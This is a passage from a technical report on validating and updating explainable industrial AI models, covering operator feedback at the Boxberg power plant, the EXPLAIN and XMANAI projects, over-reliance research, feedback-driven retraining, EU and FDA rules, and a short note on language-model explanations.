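The record should let another team repeat the review. It should include the versions of the model and the data, how engineers chose the cases, which explanation methods they used, and what each expert said before discussing it with the others. It should also list every suspicion, including those that tests did not support, with the edited images and the number of answers that changed. Engineers can then run the same tests on every later version of the model in minutes. If a released model has a fault, the company can see whether the fault never appeared in the cases, the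 reviewers overlooked it, or someone noticed it and the others persuaded them to drop it.

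## Letting end-users check the model in operation

Before release, experts review a model on cases that engineers have chosen. Interactive validation lets end-users catch some faults that this review can't, because they are the first to see how the model performs in operation on cases that nobody chose beforehand.

A model that passed its review can still be wrong about one board or pump. Its training data may also lack conditions that occur in operation. At the Boxberg power station in eastern Germany, for example, anomalies can come from changes in the quality of coal from nearby mines, or from starting up and shutting down the plant. Drift can make a good model worse over months. An output can also be correct but useless. For example, only someone on shift would know that an alert is about a pump a maintenance crew has already taken apart.

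However, end-users see one output at a time and mostly notice a model when it gets something wrong. An inspector on the factory's original line, where tags and defects occur together, would have little reason to object to a model that relies on tags. Interactive validation therefore can't make up for a weak review.

### From an alert to a recorded answer

*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators* (Dix, Koltermann et al., 2024) describes a dashboard that ABB worked on with LEAG, the owner of the Boxberg power plant, for the plant's 900-megawatt Unit Q. Four or five operators watch the unit around the clock. When something goes wrong, they may have to search hundreds of signals spread over several screens.

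The model is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of sensor readings and then tries to rebuild them. ABB trained it on data from normal operation, so it rebuilds normal readings well and abnormal ones badly. The anomaly score comes from the gap between the readings and the reconstruction. An operator uses the dashboard like this:

1. The operator picks a part of the plant, such as a coal pulveriser, sees its anomaly scores over time and selects a high one.
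2. To find out why the score is high, the operator looks at a ring chart of each sensor's share of the reconstruction error.
3. The operator clicks on a sensor and compares its actual trend with the reconstructed one, which stands in for how the signal should have looked.
4. The dashboard highlights past anomalies with a similar pattern of errors. If one of them turned out to be a clogged roller mill, the same mill may have clogged again.
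5. The operator reads the alarms that the control system raised at the time.
6. The operator decides whether the anomaly is real and, if so, who should go and look at it.
7. The operator clicks to confirm the anomaly or object to it, and can add a note.

Steps 2 to 5 use four kinds of explanation: feature importance, a counterfactual, reference cases and context. The researchers later added a fifth, a short text that summarises the others.

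The reconstructed trend can mislead because the model computes it from all the readings, including faulty ones. Suppose two sensors always agree in normal operation, and a simple autoencoder has learned to reconstruct both as their average. One sensor fails and shows 10 while the other correctly shows 6. The model reconstructs both as 8, so the ring chart shows equal error for both and the "normal" trend is wrong for both. With three such sensors showing 10, 6 and 6, the average is 7.33, and the faulty one accounts for 67% of the squared error. The ring chart is a good starting point for finding the cause, but it doesn't identify it.

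The reference cases, the ring chart and the reconstructed trend also come from the same network as the alert, so they can all be wrong together. The alarms are the only independent evidence on the screen.

### What five operators thought of it

In September 2023 the researchers showed the dashboard to operators at LEAG's training centre in Lübbenau, then interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. The five ranged from trainees with a few months' experience to people who had worked at the plant since it was built 40 years earlier. They rated each part of the dashboard from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful").

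All five found the dashboard very helpful and gave the ring chart their highest rating. The list of alarms did better than the researchers had expected. They had doubted that it would add anything because the control system already displays every alarm, but operators have to search that system by hand for the relevant ones. Reference cases would help most when someone had already found the cause of the earlier anomaly. Field operators keep a log book of repairs that could supply these causes.

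The operators agreed that the system should alert them but never intervene. They wanted to judge for themselves whether an anomaly was real before anyone acted on it. This is sensible for an autoencoder, because a high score only means the readings are unusual. It doesn't indicate what to do, and a planned shutdown can look unusual too. People can also notice things the sensors don't measure. One field operator pointed out that an engine may make a strange noise that nobody can hear in the control room.

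But operators can still depend too much on a system that only sends alerts. One operator suggested an alert threshold so that nobody would have to watch the dashboard constantly. If operators also stop watching the trends, they may take the absence of alerts as proof that nothing is wrong.

The feedback buttons raised the most concern. Operators worried that "chronic dissenters" would object to every anomaly, eventually causing the system to hide real ones. They also expected colleagues to leave conflicting notes about the same event.

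These interviews are useful for improving a display, but they are weak evidence that it works. The operators judged a demonstration that ran on exported data, and nobody measured whether they found faults faster or recognised more false alarms. Five people is also a very small sample. Even if 45% of all operators disliked the dashboard, there would be about a 5% chance that five chosen at random all liked it.

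### Which prototypes people used at work

The German partners' final report states that the EXPLAIN project integrated the anomaly dashboard into LEAG's working processes. Its more detailed account describes testing the dashboard as a secondary system at the plant simulator, then developing a concept for future use at Unit Q. The dashboard therefore seems not to have been used in the live control room.

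LEAG's electricity price prototype got further and went live on Google's cloud platform with explanations and a feedback component. It has produced a forecast every day since. Several departments tried it in their normal work, and the partners made small changes to the data and the display between rounds of testing. Researchers from Darmstadt also showed dispatchers, who plan the plants' output, a prototype in which they could object when a forecast relied on an irrelevant factor. The engineers could then correct the model with RioT or HINT. The interviews showed that the tool had to be quick to use because dispatchers have little time.

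At Boliden's flotation plant, operators saw a forecast with an uncertainty band, current sensor trends, similar past situations and a list of alternative models. According to the EXPLAIN project's guidebook, they found the sensor overview more useful than the list of models, though they liked being able to compare predictions. Some believed that a machine learning system could do better than they could because it takes in more data. They may be right, but this belief could stop an operator from questioning a bad forecast. The partners had prepared and begun the system's integration into Boliden's own IT. ITEA rates the prototype at technology readiness level 6 or higher, which normally means that a system has worked in a realistic setting but doesn't require that people use it every day.

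Viking Analytics' vibration monitoring product, the only one of these prototypes on the market, is meant to help users decide which machines need attention first, and its feedback interface is part of clearing an alert. Prodrive uses its inspection tool mainly to let people without machine learning skills set up automatic inspections at lower cost. Sales and internal use are better signs of value than praise in an interview, but they don't show that the explanations helped, because a customer may buy a vibration monitor for its alerts alone.

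### The XMANAI demonstrators

Another European project, XMANAI, tested explained models in four companies. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Black box AI*, it ran from November 2020 to April 2024 with 15 partners. *An Explainable & Secure Artificial Intelligence platform for the manufacturing industry* (Perakis, Rodriguez and Lampathaki, 2024) describes the models and results. *Integrating Explainability-by-Design for Transparent and Efficient AI in Manufacturing* (Capaccioli, Agostinho and colleagues, 2024) describes the users and how the project adapted the displays to them.

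| Company | Task | Model and explanations | Main users | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Planning production on an engine line in Valencia that makes 25 types of engine | Random forest with LIME | Line operators and manufacturing engineers | "Promising" first results and more trust |
| Whirlpool | Forecasting direct sales to consumers | Boosted decision trees with SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if scenarios | Demand planners, sales and marketing staff | Better weekly forecasts than the average baseline |
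| CNH | Finding the failing part of a machine | Isolation forest, a method for spotting unusual readings, with SHAP charts | Operators and maintenance engineers | "Medium" trust after simulated failures |
| Unimetrik | Predicting errors in laser measurements | Neural network and support vector machine with feature importance | Metrologists, who measure parts | Users perceived fewer of the most frequent errors |

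The Whirlpool case comes closest to an objective result because the forecast improved, but that doesn't show whether the explanations led the planners to make better decisions. The users also had to make the comparison by hand, because the company had no separate baseline for direct sales. At Ford, the project measured the line's efficiency and availability, but Perakis and colleagues give no figures.

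The Unimetrik system has the clearest link between an output and an action. If the model predicts large errors on one part of an object, the metrologist can turn the laser and scan that part from another angle. At CNH, the developers simplified a SHAP chart so that operators who rarely use statistics could quickly see which component had probably failed. Maintenance engineers got a more detailed matrix of anomalies and sensors for planning.

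Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Milestone in the XMANAI project* describes all four as tests under real conditions, although CNH's evaluation used simulated failures. Simulation is reasonable when real failures are rare and expensive, and it makes a controlled test easier because the organisers know which part is faulty. CNH could have given half of its operators the alerts alone and compared how often each group found the faulty part.

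None of the EXPLAIN or XMANAI evaluations described here made such a comparison, so a company can't conclude from them that explanations lead to better decisions on the plant floor. They mostly report what people thought of a system, often in sessions run by the people who had built it. One practical obstacle, according to the EXPLAIN guidebook, is that experienced operators are hard to recruit and their workload leaves little time for trials.

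### Do explanations improve decisions?

Explanations appear less useful in controlled experiments. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People did better with explained AI than with no support, but explanations added little compared with AI that gave only its prediction. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

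One danger is over-reliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines as accepting an AI system's wrong output or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. Explanations can contribute to it. *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) discusses the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation may lead people to trust wrong advice.

Explanations may help more when people later find out whether the system was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies from a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. That review had found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. This doesn't contradict Haag's result. If a person is right 70% of the time, the AI 90% and the two together 85%, the person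 does better with the AI's help, but still worse than the AI alone.

Berger and colleagues divided the studies by whether participants learned the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, people and the model together scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two alone (95% interval: 0.48 to 0.11 below). With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above, though the interval ran from 0.18 below to 0.48 above. In studies without explanations, there was no evidence that feedback mattered.

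This result is plausible, because people can only learn which explanations accompany wrong answers if they find out which answers were wrong. But only 10 of the 74 studies gave any participants feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. The typical participant also had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. An operator may work with the same system for years, and could learn far more about its weaknesses or become far more used to accepting its alerts.

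*Knowing (Not) to Know* also reports positive results from two experiments in which domain experts could either make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Experts who had first received explanations of how the AI generally worked were better at judging their own ability, which led them to delegate more often and more effectively. This suggests that a company should train operators on the model's general behaviour beforehand and not rely only on explanations of single alerts.

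Most of this research measures whether people choose the right answer from a few options, but the Boxberg operators valued the ring chart because it could show them where to look for a fault. An explanation might save an hour of searching without changing anyone's opinion about whether the alert was real, and the experiments would not detect that benefit.

Average accuracy can also hide the harm that matters most here. If a model is right in a share *p* of cases, and the user accepts a share *a* of its right answers and rejects a share *r* of its wrong ones, their joint accuracy on yes-or-no questions is:

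accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Suppose explanations turn a cautious user into a trusting one. While the model works well, the scores barely differ. After drift, the gap is large:

| User | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious: accepts 95% of right answers, rejects 50% of wrong ones | 90.5% | 77.0% |
| Trusting: accepts 99% of right answers, rejects 10% of wrong ones | 90.1% | 63.4% |

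A company that tested its display only while the model was working well would see almost no difference between these users, and the trusting one would probably rate the system more highly. It should therefore include deliberately wrong outputs in its tests and count how many of them people reject. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise recommends measuring people's recovery from the AI's errors in addition to their trust and confidence. It finds that different tasks may need different kinds of support, so a display that works for dispatchers may fail in a control room.

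### Designing the display

The Boxberg operators wanted the dashboard on a separate screen, or on an existing one only when an alert came up, because their screens are already full. Explanations on demand suit this work. The alert could name the part of the plant and the sensor with the largest error and link to the charts, though operators who trust the system most will be the least likely to open them.

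*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two ways to reduce over-reliance. One is to help people understand how reliable the system is, for instance through explanations, and the other is to make them consider the evidence for themselves. For example, a dispatcher could enter an estimate of tomorrow's price before seeing the forecast. This takes time, so it is better suited to making daily decisions than to responding to a fault that is getting worse by the minute.

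Operators also need to know how certain an output is. The EXPLAIN guidebook recommends showing this for both forecasts and anomalies, because a prediction without it can look more reliable than it is. The text summary at Boxberg can mislead operators because it labels any anomaly score above the 75th percentile "very high". If the percentile is calculated from all scores, a quarter of them would get this label, including many from normal operation. It would be more informative to show past results, such as "field checks confirmed 6 of the last 20 alerts like this one".

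The number of alerts depends mainly on the threshold. Suppose a model scores 30 parts of a plant every ten minutes, which makes 4,320 scores a day, and one real fault occurs each day. If 1% of normal scores exceed the threshold, operators get about 43 false alerts a day, and only one alert in 44 is real. If 0.1% exceed it, they get about four false alerts, and roughly one in five is real. The higher threshold may miss weak signs of a fault, but operators are much more likely to investigate the alerts they get.

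One operator proposed a slider so that people could set their own alert thresholds, because some like earlier warnings than others. This could cause confusion at a change of shift, when a screen with no alert might mean different things to two people. The company could let operators ask for more alerts but set a level above which everyone gets an alert.

Giving feedback should be part of something operators already do, such as clearing an alert. The guidebook recommends collecting it directly on the live dashboard. But a click that only clears an alert is ambiguous, because the operator may have fixed the fault, judged the alert false or just wanted it off the screen. Four buttons would be enough: "real fault", "false alarm", "already known" and "not sure". "Already known" would cover the alert about the dismantled pump, which was correct but wasn't useful to the operators. The software should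 save the answer with the readings, the model's version and the explanation the operator saw.

The operator's answer is only an opinion until someone checks the equipment. Field operators at Boxberg already do this and record what they repaired. If the company linked the log book to the alerts, operators could learn which of their judgements were right. Most of the experiments left out this kind of feedback. Price forecasts are easier to check because the actual price is soon known. Operators also need a button for reporting faults that didn't trigger an alert. Otherwise the records will include the model's false alarms but none of the faults it missed.

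## Turning feedback into model updates

An operator's click doesn't change a model by itself. Suppose the anomaly dashboard in a power station raises an alert about a coal pulveriser at 2:10 in the morning, and the operator clicks "false alarm". Before the click can affect any later alert, people have to find out whether the operator was right, decide what to change and check that the change does no harm. They could divide the decisions like this:

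| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Software saves the verdict with everything the operator saw | The operator, by giving the verdict |
| Screen | Experts compare the verdict with repair records and other verdicts | A domain expert |
| Choose a remedy | The team hides similar alerts, corrects labels, retrains the model or repairs a sensor | Engineers propose; a domain expert approves anything that hides alerts |
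| Test | Engineers run the changed system on held-out data and past faults | Engineers, using limits set beforehand |
| Review | Experts repeat the explanation review | Domain experts |
| Deploy | The new version runs beside the old one, then replaces it | The plant manager |
| Watch | Engineers track alerts, verdicts and explanations | Engineers, with reports from operators |
| Roll back | The old version takes over again | The shift supervisor, without waiting for an engineer |

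### Recording the click

The record should hold the operator's verdict, the readings, the anomaly score, the explanation on the screen, and the versions of the model, the explanation software and the alert threshold. If the software saves only "false alarm, 2:10", engineers can't reproduce what the operator objected to.

EXPLAIN's architecture has eight components for this work. Data management stores readings and verdicts in fixed versions of each data set, and data monitoring checks for drift. A development environment and a training component produce new models and log every experiment. A registry keeps versions of models and explainers (the programs that compute explanations), and a serving component runs them. The feedback component shows explanations and collects verdicts. Model monitoring tracks performance and can start retraining.

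Faubel and colleagues require the system to track which explainer belongs to each model and to keep the generated explanations. It should also track the data and domain knowledge behind each explanation. They list tracing the explainers as a "must" but monitoring their quality only as a "should". This is a weakness, because an explainer that was sound before an update can go wrong afterward.

The EXPLAIN project's guidebook suggests running explainers as separate services because they can need a lot of computation. A separate service can keep using an old model after the model is updated. Suppose a new model gives a reading a score of 0.81 and the baseline a score of 0.10. Attributions that satisfy completeness should then add up to the difference, 0.71. If they add up to 0.52, the explainer may still be using the old model, which gave the same reading 0.62 and the baseline 0.10. Engineers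 can run this check automatically after every update.

In 2023 much of the architecture was missing, including feedback on explanations, automated retraining, and, in the electronics partners' system, alerting and data monitoring. According to the German partners' final report, the University of Hildesheim and ABB later built a demonstrator with version control, stores for models and data, and automatic checks of data selection and models. The plan also required the system to keep artificial examples separate from real plant data. Otherwise, someone might mistake a counterexample for a reading from the plant.

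### Screening the verdict

A domain expert should first check whether a field crew has inspected the equipment. If operators disagree, the team can weight their verdicts as in a training session, but a repair record is better evidence than any vote.

A correct alert can also look wrong if the fault is labelled late. *Model-Free Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework in Multivariate Time-Series of Industrial Dynamical Systems* (2024) points out that operators may label a fault only once people can measure its effects, or at the next inspection round. Suppose a crew finds a worn roller in the pulveriser at 8:10, six hours after the alert, and marks the fault as starting then. With a reading every ten minutes, 36 readings from those six hours are labelled normal. If the model flagged all of them, they count as 36 false alarms.

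The expert should therefore wait until the next inspection to give a verdict, and then estimate when the fault began. This delays the update, but a wrong label could train the model to miss the early signs it is meant to detect.

### Filter, relabel or retrain

If the crew finds nothing wrong, the right remedy depends on why the model raised the alert.

A filter hides similar alerts without changing the model. It suits unusual but harmless events, such as a planned test. Relabelling corrects the stored data but does not affect the model until the next training run. Because the Boxberg model learns from normal operation, relabelling a false alarm would mean adding its readings to the normal examples. Retraining makes sense when many verdicts reveal the same weakness, or when conditions have changed permanently. If the cause is a broken sensor, the plant should repair it, because retraining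 on its readings would make the model treat them as normal.

Retraining can take hours or days, so an operator may not see any effect of their feedback during the same shift. A partial update can be much faster. In *DAICS* (2020), a system for detecting anomalies in industrial control systems, when a technician marks an alarm as false, the system retrains only the output section of the network that caused it. This retraining took about 400 milliseconds on average for 100 passes through a small batch of data.

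The speed of a 400-millisecond update is attractive, but it leaves no time for anyone to review the model. If the technician was wrong, the network has already started learning to accept a fault. It would be safer to train the new section immediately but keep it out of service until it passes a test.

### How the false-alarm filter works

For the Boxberg dashboard, ABB developed a filter that applies an operator's verdict to similar cases. It uses a siamese network, which consists of two neural networks with identical weights. Each network turns a stretch of sensor readings into a short list of numbers. The distance between the two lists measures how different the situations are.

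A common way to train such a network uses pairs of examples and this loss:

L = s × d² + (1 − s) × max(0, m − d)²

Here *d* is the distance between the two examples, *s* is 1 if they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise, and *m* is the minimum distance the network should keep between examples of different kinds. Suppose *m* is 1. If two harmless start-ups are 0.6 apart, the loss is 0.36, and training moves them closer. If a start-up and a worn bearing are 0.6 apart, the loss is 0.16, and training moves them apart until the distance reaches 1.

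Pairing events produces more training examples from a small number of verdicts. Ten false alarms and ten real faults make 190 pairs, of which 90 are of the same kind and 100 are different. ABB examined siamese networks, which train on such pairs, because operators would give only limited feedback. But 190 pairs from 20 events contain far less information than 190 separate events.

When a new alert arrives, the filter looks for past cases that operators have judged. *Pattern-Based Time-Series Risk Scoring for Anomaly Detection and Alert Filtering* (2024) describes one way to combine their verdicts, though it uses a similarity measure for time series and not necessarily a siamese network:

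1. Discard past cases that aren't similar enough to the new alert.
2. Keep the *k* most similar of the rest.
3. Average their anomaly labels, with 1 for a real anomaly and 0 for a false alarm.
4. Show the alert if the average reaches a threshold, and otherwise treat it as normal.

If one of the five most similar cases was real, the average is 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 would hide the alert and a threshold of 0.2 would show it. In the paper's maintenance case study, using similarity improved precision by about 10 to 15% without reducing the share of real events caught.

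These steps don't cover an alert with no similar precedent. A program that followed them literally could count zero votes and label the alert normal. A company should instead always show such alerts.

The most dangerous failure occurs when two situations look alike but have different causes. A pump may vibrate similarly during a start-up and when a bearing is worn. If the network receives only vibration data, dismissing one alert during a start-up could hide a bearing fault weeks later, so the filter should also compare the operating mode. It should also need verdicts from more than one person, expire after a set time and never hide alerts with very high scores.

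The guidebook lists a method called "Spamfilter" for stopping similar anomalies from recurring, which appears to be the same filter that the final report describes. The report explains how the filter works but gives no figures for the false alarms it removed or the real faults it hid, and the number of hidden faults matters more in a power station.

Other siamese networks for anomaly detection have made many mistakes. The best one in *Real-World Anomaly Detection by using Digital Twin Systems and Weakly-Supervised Learning* (2020) had a false positive rate of about 9% and a false negative rate of about 12%. With 9,900 normal readings and 100 faults, that would mean about 890 false alarms and 12 missed faults. The paper describes these rates as still rather large and recommends that experts re-inspect and extend the labels over time.

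### When to retrain

Faubel and colleagues let engineers start retraining by hand. The system can also start it when new data or labels arrive, or when performance falls below a limit. Drift monitoring should work without feedback and send an alert when a measure passes its limit.

One common measure of data drift is the population stability index. Engineers divide a sensor's range into bands and compare the share of readings in each band during training, *q*, with the share now, *p*:

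PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

Suppose coal moisture was low in 50% of the training readings, medium in 30% and high in 20%. After a change of supplier, the shares become 30%, 30% and 40%. The index is 0.10 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.24. A common rule of thumb is that 0.1 is worth checking and 0.25 is a major change.

The index can't detect concept drift if the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so engineers also need operators' verdicts on alerts. If operators used to confirm 40% of alerts but confirmed only 20 of the last 100, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, which would normally move the figure by no more than about 10 points. But a new operator who rejects every alert could cause the same drop, so the team should check the figures for each shift before retraining the model.

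*From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes TAMIS, a system for electricity production that ranks deviations in a daily report and that engineers retrain repeatedly on experts' feedback. Experts said the report let them concentrate on the most critical deviations. Most of the remaining false positives came from events unlike the training data. Some of these events may be new normal conditions that the model should learn, while others may be rare events that should trigger an alert every time. Only someone who knows the plant can tell which are which.

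In EXPLAIN's architecture, the monitoring component can trigger retraining and then deploy the new model once the registry has stored it. A company that uses this function can let retraining start automatically, but should block deployment until the model has passed its tests and an expert review.

### The faults that feedback never shows

Operators mostly judge what the model shows them. Suppose a model scores 10,000 readings, of which 100 are faults. It flags 200 readings, and 80 of those are real:

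| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

If operators judge every alert correctly, the company learns that 40% of its alerts are real, but it can't calculate that the model catches 80% of faults because it doesn't know about the 20 faults the model missed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

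A model trained only on the judged alerts would greatly overestimate how common faults are, because faults are 40% of those 200 readings but 1% of all readings. Its training data would also contain no examples of the kind of fault that the old model misses.

The obvious remedy is to have experts examine a random sample of the unflagged readings. If they check 500 of the 9,800, they should expect to find about one of the 20 faults among them, with a 35% chance of finding none.

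Finding one fault in 500 audited readings is not very informative either. Each audited reading represents 19.6 unflagged ones, so the best estimate is about 20 missed faults. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 109, so the model might catch anywhere from 42% to 99% of faults.

Experts can find more faults by concentrating on readings that almost triggered an alert. Suppose 12 of the 20 missed faults are among the 980 unflagged readings with the highest scores. If the experts check 250 of those and 250 of the other 8,820, they should find about three faults. To estimate the total, engineers have to count each fault found in the first group as 3.9 and each found in the second as 35.3, because the experts checked a much larger share of the first group.

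They shouldn't drop the second group to save time, because a model that relies on a shortcut can give a real fault a very low score, and only the second group could reveal this. Repair logs and operators' reports of missed faults also help, but they contain only faults that somebody eventually noticed.

A filter adds to the problem. Suppose it hides 100 of the 120 false alarms and 10 of the 80 real ones. Operators now see 90 alerts, 70 of them real, so the share of real alerts rises from 40% to 78%. The share of faults caught falls from 80% to 70%, but the dashboard doesn't show this because operators no longer judge the hidden alerts. A company should keep sending operators a random sample of hidden alerts. If it sends 22 of the 110, they will probably include about two real faults, with only about a 10% chance of including none.

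### Training on the model's own influence

Feedback also depends on how people respond to the model's alerts. Suppose a model issues 100 alerts for overheating bearings, and 40 are correct. Crews repair 30 of those bearings in time, and the other 10 fail. If engineers label alerts by whether a failure followed, only 10 look correct. A model trained on these labels would learn that the warning signs are usually harmless, and it might stop alerting crews to real faults.

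The software should therefore record what people did after an alert, and the label should describe what the crew found inside the machine. Even then, operators see the model's prediction before they give their own judgment. If they wrongly confirm 12 of the 120 false alarms, the data will contain 92 faults instead of the 80 real ones, and 13% of those records will be wrong. The retrained model will tend to repeat those mistakes, and operators may then confirm them again.

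Engineers can measure this influence by giving a few cases to an expert without showing the model's output. If the expert labels far fewer of them as faults than the operators did, the operators are probably following the model.

### Testing for forgetting

A network that trains only on recent feedback can lose earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the original data contain 5,000 stretches of readings, including 500 from start-ups, and the new feedback contains 200, none from start-ups. Training on the 200 alone doesn't penalize errors on start-ups, so the network may begin to make them.

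The usual remedy for forgetting is to mix old data with new. If each training batch of 100 is half old and half new, it contains about five start-ups, and errors on them raise the loss again. Updating only part of the network, as DAICS does, limits forgetting but doesn't rule it out.

Engineers also need a permanent collection of past faults that no training run may use. They should test each new version of the model on every case separately, because its average score could improve even if it no longer detects a rare fault that once stopped the plant. The collection should also include the edited photographs or signals from earlier reviews, because new feedback can cause the model to relearn an old shortcut. Domain experts should then review new cases, including some from the conditions that prompted the update.

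### Running the new model beside the old one

Faubel and colleagues want the system to support shadow, canary and A/B deployment. In shadow deployment, the new model receives live data but nobody acts on its outputs. In canary deployment, a small part of the plant uses the new model first. An A/B test splits cases or users between versions and compares the results.

Shadow deployment is the safest start, and it can reduce the missing-label problem. Suppose the old model flags the same 200 readings as before. The new model drops 50 of those alerts, 5 of which were real, and adds 30 others, 12 of which are real. Operators have already judged the 50 as part of their work, so experts need to check only the 30 new ones. The new model catches 87 faults instead of 80 and raises 93 false alarms instead of 120.

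The comparison also reveals 12 of the 20 faults that the old model missed, which is far more than the random audit of 500 readings would find. It can't reveal the 8 faults that both models missed, so some random auditing is still necessary.

During a canary release, the team should watch the explanations as well as the alerts. If the same sensor suddenly dominates every chart, the model may have learned a new shortcut, or the explainer may have failed. Before the release, the team should write down the limits that would trigger a rollback. The old model needs its own explainer, filter and threshold, so the software should restore all four together. Engineers should mark the feedback collected under the failed version, because it describes alerts that the old model might never have raised.

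### Updates that users don't expect

The new model in this example is better overall, but it misses five faults that the old one caught. Operators who have learned to rely on the old model for those faults may stop checking for them.

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues had people work with a simulated AI adviser and learn when to trust it, then replaced it with a more accurate one. When the new adviser made mistakes where the old one had been right, people and adviser together did worse despite the new adviser's higher accuracy.

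Their compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In the example, the old model was right about 9,860 readings. The new one is wrong about 23 of those (the 5 lost faults and 18 new false alarms), so the score is 99.8%. The score is this high only because faults are rare. For faults alone, it is 75 out of 80, or 94%. Engineers should therefore calculate it separately for faults, and for each type of fault if there are enough cases.

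Bansal and colleagues also propose adding a penalty to the training loss for errors on examples that the old model got right. A higher penalty makes the new model more compatible with the old one but can make it less accurate. The penalty can also preserve a shortcut. The factory's tag rule was right about 950 of 1,000 boards. A model that examines the joints and is right 93% of the time, whether or not the tag is right, would get only about 93% of those 950 boards right, so a heavy penalty would push it back towards relying on the tags.

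When an update corrects a shortcut, it makes more sense to accept the lower compatibility and tell people what has changed. "Version 7 catches more worn rollers but misses some clogged ones" is more useful to an operator than a new accuracy figure. Showing operators a few examples of both before their first shift with the new version would help more than a note in a log.

### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act will regulate some of these steps for high-risk systems, but most of its high-risk obligations don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, partly because technical standards were late. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for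 stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

Many industrial models won't be high-risk. The Act's high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, for example, but the 2026 changes narrowed "safety component" to systems that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems meant only for performance optimisation, user assistance or quality control unrelated to safety don't count. The circuit board inspection and the price forecasts in EXPLAIN would therefore probably fall outside the definition. Whether the Boxberg dashboard meets it could depend on whether its provider presents it as a safety system or as help with troubleshooting.

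Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, override its outputs and stop it. An update can make their understanding out of date, which gives companies a legal as well as a practical reason to explain what changed. The EXPLAIN guidebook quotes this part of the Act from a version written before it was adopted, so companies should use the current text.

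Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. It was not itself postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until the EU's delayed rules defining those systems apply. Operators' verdicts would be useful evidence for this monitoring, provided the company also looks for faults that nobody flagged. Article 15 directly addresses the model's influence on its own data by requiring providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding into later operation.

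A substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a system that keeps learning are exempt if the provider specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them. A plant that substantially modifies a supplier's high-risk model can legally become its provider and take on the provider's duties. The plant should agree with the supplier on who is responsible before retraining such a model on the plant's own feedback.

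### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for planned updates, though only for medical devices. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer describe future changes when it first applies to sell an AI-enabled device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again for each one.

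The plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how they will be developed, tested and introduced, and assess their effects. A maker of software that detects pneumonia might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release a new version only if it finds at least as many cases as the current one on every scanner already in use. Adding a second disease would go beyond that plan. The guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

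A plan of this kind suits retraining on new data much better than a filter that changes with every click. The manufacturer can test a retrained version against fixed limits, but it can't list in advance every alert that the filter might hide after an operator's verdict. To cover such a filter in a plan, the manufacturer would have to limit what the filter may do, for example by capping the share of alerts it hides and requiring a random check of them.

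Power station and factory operators don't need the FDA's permission, but they could write the same three-part plan before their first update. Engineers and domain experts would then know which changes the engineers can release after routine tests and which must go back to the experts for review.

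## Applying the stages to language models

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can give reasons for its answer in ordinary sentences. This may help with a problem in all three stages, that explanations can be hard to understand, because a maintenance planner who can't interpret a heatmap can read a paragraph. However, the model produces its reasons the same way it produces its answer, by predicting likely text, and those reasons may not be what determined the answer.

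The EXPLAIN project's guidebook advises companies to evaluate a model and its explanations separately, and adds that operators often don't distinguish the two. When the explanation is a heatmap, engineers can at least point out that a separate program drew it. A language model puts the answer and the explanation in one paragraph, so operators have even less reason to tell them apart.

### The rolling-mill chatbot

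The guidebook barely covers language models, but one use case in the EXPLAIN project eventually relied on one. Rolling mills record most of their maintenance work as free text. The project's German partners planned to analyse these records with topic modelling, which groups documents by words that tend to occur together, to find problems that recur over long periods.

The partners' first attempts gave useful insights, but users said in interviews that interactive help with finding information would be much more useful than an analysis. ChatGPT, which came out after the project started, had also changed what people expected. In 2024 the partners therefore switched to a chatbot for maintenance planning. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question.

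The partners weren't sure they could legally use the proprietary data, so they built the demonstrator on public ABB product information. This was a reasonable way to show the idea, but product documents can't show a pattern such as the same bearing failing every winter in one mill. The demonstrator might have found such a pattern if it had used the proprietary data as originally planned.

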